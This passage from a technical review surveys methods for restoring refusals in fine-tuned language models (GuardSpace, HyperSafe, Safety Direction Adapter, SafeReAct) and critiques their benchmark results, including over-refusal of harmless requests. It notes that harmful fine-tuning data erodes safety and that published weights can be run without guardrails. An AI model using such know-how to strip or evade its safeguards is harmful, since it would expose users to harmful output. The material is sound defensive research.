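To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5%, the operator needs 59 tasks, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A limit of 1% takes 299 tasks, and a limit of 0.05%, close to the refusal rate of Anthropic's cascade, takes about 6,000. In a second agent test, Gao had only 23 independent harmless tasks, too few to support even a 10% limit, and so set no threshold despite an AUC of 0.874.

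Recalibrating an alarm after a model update takes more work for agents than for chat. For chat, an operator can run each stored prompt through the new model in a single pass. But an updated agent may take different steps and receive different tool results, so the operator has to run the harmless tasks again from the start.

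## Restoring refusals in fine-tuned models without retraining them

Companies often fine-tune an open chat model on their own data, for example to sort news stories or answer medical questions. This can weaken the model's refusals even if the data is harmless, because refusals depend on the same weights as the model's other abilities and nothing in the new data maintains them. The alignment tax is the reverse effect, in which safety training reduces ability.

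Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, measured how much fine-tuning weakens refusals in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Before fine-tuning, Llama gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. When it was fine-tuned separately on each of 12 ordinary datasets, the average rose to 23.3%. The rate was 0.8% after training on news classification and 85.6% after training on OpenHermes, a collection of general instructions and answers. Earlier research suggests that refusals are easily lost because they depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer, so a small change in how the model begins can remove them.

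Results are more mixed for models that people have published online. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared eight relatives of Llama 3.2 1B with Meta's chat version. On a safety scale from 0 to 100, the eight scored 4.9 points lower on average, or 3.1 points lower excluding the pretrained model, which never had chat training. Four fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B were about as safe as the original on average, but their rate of answering harmless requests was 20 points lower.

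A developer who controls the fine-tuning can constrain it to protect refusals, but someone who downloads a finished model can only edit its weights or add a guardrail that works while the model runs.

### Constraining the fine-tuning itself

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, describe GuardSpace, which keeps a model's response to harmful prompts fixed while the rest of its behaviour changes. Despite the title, it is a training method. Let the columns of X be the activations that enter a layer when the original model reads a sample of harmful prompts. Ordinary LoRA adds a trained matrix BA to the layer's weights. GuardSpace adds BAP instead, where P is a projection that deletes every direction the harmful prompts use. Since PX = 0,

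(W′ + BAP)X = W′X

whatever values B and A take during training. W′ is the original weight matrix minus the starting value of BAP, so the layer also begins with its original behaviour. AlphaSteer uses the same mathematics to shield harmless prompts from steering, whereas GuardSpace shields harmful prompts from fine-tuning.

GuardSpace also starts B and A from the parts of the weight matrix that matter least on harmful prompts, but the projection provides most of the protection. In one test, 3.6% of answers were harmful with both, 5.2% without these starting values and 52.0% without the projection. GuardSpace needs a large enough sample of harmful prompts. With 120, 24.8% of answers were harmful, but the rate levelled off at 4% to 6% once the sample exceeded about 220.

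The next table covers Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, mostly GSM8K arithmetic problems. Zhang and colleagues ran all the methods themselves. SafeInstr adds safety examples to the training data, AsFT penalises weight changes that lead away from the model's safety training, and Safe LoRA edits the weights after fine-tuning.

| Method | Harmful answers: clean data | 10% harmful data | 20% harmful data | GSM8K: clean data | 10% harmful data | 20% harmful data |
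|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 8.8% | 56.0% | 60.0% | 24.6% | 23.8% | 24.6% |
| SafeInstr | 5.2% | 17.6% | 43.6% | 20.5% | 19.3% | 20.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 36.0% | 40.8% | 24.6% | 23.6% | 24.0% |
| AsFT | 2.4% | 14.4% | 20.8% | 23.2% | 26.0% | 24.8% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 3.6% | 2.4% | 26.0% | 28.0% | 24.4% |

Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers 2.4% of the time and scored 13.8% on GSM8K. GuardSpace did far better than the other methods when the training data contained harmful examples, as it might if an attacker had tampered with it. With clean data, which most companies have, AsFT was just as safe as GuardSpace but scored about 3 points lower on GSM8K.

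GuardSpace was not the best choice for every model. On Gemma 2 9B, when 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, SafeInstr and GuardSpace both left 2.8% of answers harmful, but SafeInstr scored 76.2% on GSM8K and GuardSpace 70.2%. Gemma scored 77.2% before fine-tuning, so a developer would have gotten a better GSM8K score by not fine-tuning it. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether any of the methods made models refuse harmless requests.

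### HyperSafe generates a detector for each model

HyperSafe is for people who don't want to change their fine-tuned model. A small transformer, called the side network, runs beside the model and scores each prompt from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. If the score is 0.5 or higher, the system refuses. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

The side network has 12 layers, each a quarter as wide as the main model's, and 3% to 4% as many parameters as the main model. Each layer receives a mixture:

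input = μ × (compressed activation from the main model) + (1 − μ) × (output of the previous side layer)

where μ is a number between 0 and 1 that can differ between layers. The last layer's outputs, averaged over the prompt, go to a small classifier. Information flows only from the main model to the side network, so HyperSafe reads activations without changing them. It is a post-hoc guardrail, and it can lower a task score by no more than the share of prompts it refuses.

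Fine-tuning can make an ordinary probe unreliable, and training a new side network for every fine-tuned model would take time and labelled data. Aliev and colleagues therefore train a hypernetwork, a second network that outputs the side network's weights. They fine-tune the base model separately on 18 datasets and train a side network for each resulting model, using about 7,000 harmful prompts plus harmless prompts from that model's dataset. They then run 50 prompts from each dataset through the matching model and average the final token's activation at every layer. These averages summarize how fine-tuning changed the model. The hypernetwork learns to turn each model's averages into side-network weights that resemble the trained ones and classify prompts correctly.

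For a new fine-tuned model, an operator needs only 50 prompts from the model's subject area and no harmful examples. Generating the side network takes less than a minute on one GPU. But someone must first do the work on the 18 models, and repeat it for every base model.

### HyperSafe against a one-example repair

The researchers tested HyperSafe on 12 datasets, each time using a hypernetwork trained without the datasets being tested. The only weight-changing defence they ran was OneShot, which fine-tunes the model briefly on a single safety example. They compare HyperSafe's features with those of SafeInstr, Safe LoRA and a third method, but report no measurements for that comparison. In the table, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI are two more sets of harmful prompts, and the task score is the average over the 12 datasets.

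| | Llama 3 8B: task score | Harmful: BeaverTails | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | Qwen2 7B: task score | Harmful: BeaverTails | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 47.7 | 4.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 53.4 | 3.6% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 69.3 | 22.4% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 73.0 | 19.2% | 18.6% | 30.8% |
| With OneShot | 54.0 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 66.6 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6.6% |
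| With HyperSafe | 68.5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 72.8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

HyperSafe blocked nearly everything harmful and lowered the average task score by less than a point. OneShot also removed most of the harmful answers, but it lowered Llama's task score by 15 points. Most of that loss came from a few datasets. On ARC, a set of science questions, the score fell from 86.6 to 18.8, while on five other datasets it changed by less than 2 points. This looks more like training that went wrong on some models than a consistent effect of retraining. Aliev and colleagues ran OneShot themselves, and its developers might have noticed the problem and adjusted the settings.

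HyperSafe's effect on harmless requests is harder to judge because nobody ran an over-refusal benchmark. Mistaken refusals show up only as lower task scores, and they were not spread evenly across datasets. On Llama, the score fell from 94.1 to 90.6 for news classification and from 37.8 to 34.4 for Dolly, a set of everyday instructions. If refusals scored zero and the refused prompts were typical, HyperSafe refused about 9% of the Dolly prompts. The paper's statement that task accuracy stays within one point is true of the average but not of these two datasets on Llama. On Qwen, neither score fell by more than 0.2 points.

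Some of the figures also need checking. For the Llama model fine-tuned on ARC without HyperSafe, the rate of harmful answers is 41.7% in one table and 8.6% in another, apparently on the same test. Llama's average score on competition mathematics rose from 33.8 to 34.1 with HyperSafe, but HyperSafe can only make the model refuse, which cannot add correct answers, so the two runs must have differed in some other way.

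Aliev and colleagues also compared HyperSafe with Llama Guard 4, a text classifier with 12 billion parameters. Llama Guard 4 missed 6.5% of AdvBench and 53.6% of BeaverTails. HyperSafe had an advantage on BeaverTails because its training prompts came from the same collection. More importantly, the researchers did not set the two detectors to the same false positive rate, so HyperSafe may have caught more harmful prompts because it flags more prompts overall.

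Each model may not need its own side network. One generated for a LoRA model also worked on a fully fine-tuned version of the same model, where at most 0.1% of answers were harmful and the task score fell by no more than 0.3 points. When Aliev and colleagues built the fingerprint without prompts from the model's own subject, safety barely changed, but scores fell by about 2 points on some datasets. Tailoring the detector therefore seems to reduce false alarms more than it improves detection. The researchers did not test a much simpler alternative, an ordinary linear probe refitted to each model with public harmful prompts. Duan found that refitting restored nearly all the accuracy that probes had lost.

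They did not test jailbreaks or long prompts either. The side network averages over the whole prompt, and the Gemini probes that also averaged this way missed almost every attack hidden in a long text.

### Safety Direction Adapter is a weight edit

Safety Direction Adapter (SDA) also avoids training, but it works in a different way. Han and Takahashi take the original chat model and compute a direction v, equal to its average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones, scaled to length one. In their main version, each layer has its own v. They then add a small correction to the weight matrices W through which each layer writes to the residual stream:

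ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

Suppose a matrix originally writes y = Wx. With the correction, it writes

y′ = y + λ(v · y)v

At λ = 0.2, the setting for the smaller models, a layer that wrote 5 units along v now writes 6, and one that wrote −5 now writes −6. The patch amplifies each layer's existing harmfulness signal, whether positive or negative. An engineer could get exactly the same result by steering, adding λ(v · y)v to each layer's output while the model runs.

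For SDA, Han and Takahashi instead add ΔW to the stored weights and call the result a persistent weight edit. SDA is therefore not post-hoc in the sense used here, even though it needs no training and an operator can remove it by subtracting ΔW. Like constant steering, it alters the computation on every prompt, so the damage has no fixed limit.

One direction serves every model fine-tuned from the same original, and computing it for a small model takes a minute or two on one GPU. Han and Takahashi compared SDA with two other reusable patches on the eight relatives of Llama 3.2 1B. SafetyLock steers activations while the model runs, and RESTA adds a large correction to the weights. Higher scores are better in every column:

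| | Safety | Resistance to cyber misuse | Harmless requests answered | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| SafetyLock (steering) | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 |
| RESTA (weight edit) | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| SDA (weight edit) | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

Steering did worse than the two weight edits in this comparison, nearly halving the share of harmless requests that the models answered. But Han and Takahashi used one fixed strength for SafetyLock without tuning it, and strong, constant steering has also reduced answers to harmless requests in most other experiments.

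The last column is almost no use for judging capability. It averages MMLU and another reasoning test, and guessing on MMLU alone would bring the average to about 12.5, so models that score 7.3 are probably failing to answer in the expected format. Larger models give better evidence. On four fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5 27B, SDA raised safety by 5.6 points, but the share of harmless requests answered fell by 7.6 points and knowledge and reasoning fell by 2.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, safety rose by only 1.3 points and the share of harmless requests answered fell by 4.4.

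The choice of harmless prompts seems to explain some of the over-refusal. Han and Takahashi's harmless average included prompts from over-refusal and knowledge tests, and subtracting it pushes the model away from how it handles such prompts. When they replaced those prompts with everyday Alpaca instructions for two models that SDA had made more likely to refuse, both models answered more harmless requests than they had without a patch.

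The safety gains are uncertain. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Three judges answering a yes-or-no question at random would all agree 25% of the time. Using one judge instead of the majority could turn a gain in safety into a loss. A version of Llama with its refusals deliberately removed also scored only 1.9 points lower on safety than the original, so the benchmark may not be very sensitive to refusals.

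### Whether post-training erases refusals or masks them

HyperSafe adds a new detector, but Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that a fine-tuned model still has the ability to refuse. The team, led by CISPA, a German research centre for information security, studied reasoning models such as the small versions of DeepSeek-R1. They hypothesise that training on long chains of thought makes reasoning so dominant that it masks this ability without erasing it.

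Their first piece of evidence is that showing the R1 model based on Llama 8B a few examples of refusals lowered its harmful answers on AdvBench from 29% to 1%, with no change to its weights. Its GSM8K score fell from 88% to 77%. This shows that the model can still refuse, but it could be following the new examples instead of recovering its earlier refusal behavior.

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues scored each weight's importance for a task by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. They then removed the top 40% of weights for reasoning problems by setting them to zero, but kept any that were also in the top 30% for a safety dataset. This clearly reduced harmful answers in both models they tested. Removing 20% of the weights at random had little effect.

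The result fits the masking hypothesis, but the control was too weak to establish it. The main procedure spared the weights that mattered for safety, while the control removed weights at random. A better control would spare the same weights and remove those important for some unrelated skill. The pruned models may also have given fewer harmful answers because they were worse at answering anything, and the paper does not report how well they wrote.

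There is also some doubt about what was being masked. The paper describes the hidden mechanism as belonging to the original model, but also notes that the R1 models did not start from safety-trained ones. Any refusals they retain might have come from pretraining text or the reasoning examples. Duan's success in refitting probes offers some independent support for the weaker claim that fine-tuned models still contain information about which requests are harmful.

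### Reactivating refusals takes training

Li and colleagues use the pruned model as a teacher. Their method, SafeReAct, trains LoRA adapters in the full model with two losses:

alignment loss = ‖h(trained model) − h(pruned model)‖ on harmful prompts

retain loss = ‖h(trained model) − h(original model)‖ on reasoning examples

The pruned model also receives a reminder not to write anything harmful, which makes its activations a clearer target. Training takes 300 steps, starting with nearly all the weight on the first loss and ending with the two losses weighted equally. The researchers ran everything on a single GPU.

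SafeReAct is thus further training, with no detector or steering when the model runs. It is a close relative of circuit breakers, except that it pulls activations on harmful prompts towards values that the model can already produce. Li and colleagues compared the two methods with SafeChain, the set of reasoned refusals that had lowered reasoning scores in Huang and colleagues' tests. These are averages over the same four reasoning models:

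| | Harmful answers: JailbreakBench | Harmful answers: AdvBench | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | 26.8% | 91.8% | 81.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 26.8% | 23.0% | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| SafeChain | 12.8% | 7.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% |
| SafeReAct | 0.3% | 0.5% | 90.8% | 80.3% |

SafeReAct removed nearly all the harmful answers and lowered the score on each mathematics test by about one point. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose by at most 2 percentage points, to no more than 4%, though Li and colleagues counted refusals by matching stock phrases. In a medical model, harmful answers fell from 66% to 6%, and its medical exam score fell from 77% to 74%.

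Circuit breakers worked on the Llama model but hardly at all on the three Qwen models. Li and colleagues suspect that the training texts were too unlike the Qwen models' own writing. If so, new texts might have fixed the problem. They also chose how much to prune by checking results on JailbreakBench, which they then used as a test, and they report no results for attacks designed against the finished model.

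### Where the guardrail and the training methods meet

Of these comparisons, only HyperSafe against OneShot evaluates a read-only internal guardrail and further training on the same models and tests. HyperSafe easily outperformed OneShot, but OneShot is a weak representative of training methods. SafeReAct lowers capability scores by about a point, which is close to HyperSafe's drop, but the two were tested on different models and tasks, so we can't tell from these scores which preserves more capability.

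GuardSpace would be a stronger rival to HyperSafe, and Yibo Yang and Bernard Ghanem worked on both. Both papers tested Qwen2 7B and used the same model to judge harmful answers. However, GuardSpace's Qwen result comes from fine-tuning on GSM8K with harmful examples mixed in, while HyperSafe used GSM8K only to train its hypernetwork and mixed in none. A fair test would fine-tune Qwen on the same clean data with and without GuardSpace, add HyperSafe to the unprotected version, and compare the two models' task scores at matched rates of harmful answers and mistaken refusals.

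The choice also depends on who needs the protection. GuardSpace can't help someone who has already downloaded a finished model, and HyperSafe protects users only if the operator keeps it on. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run them without the side network, but refusals in the weights stay until someone removes them or fine-tunes the model again.
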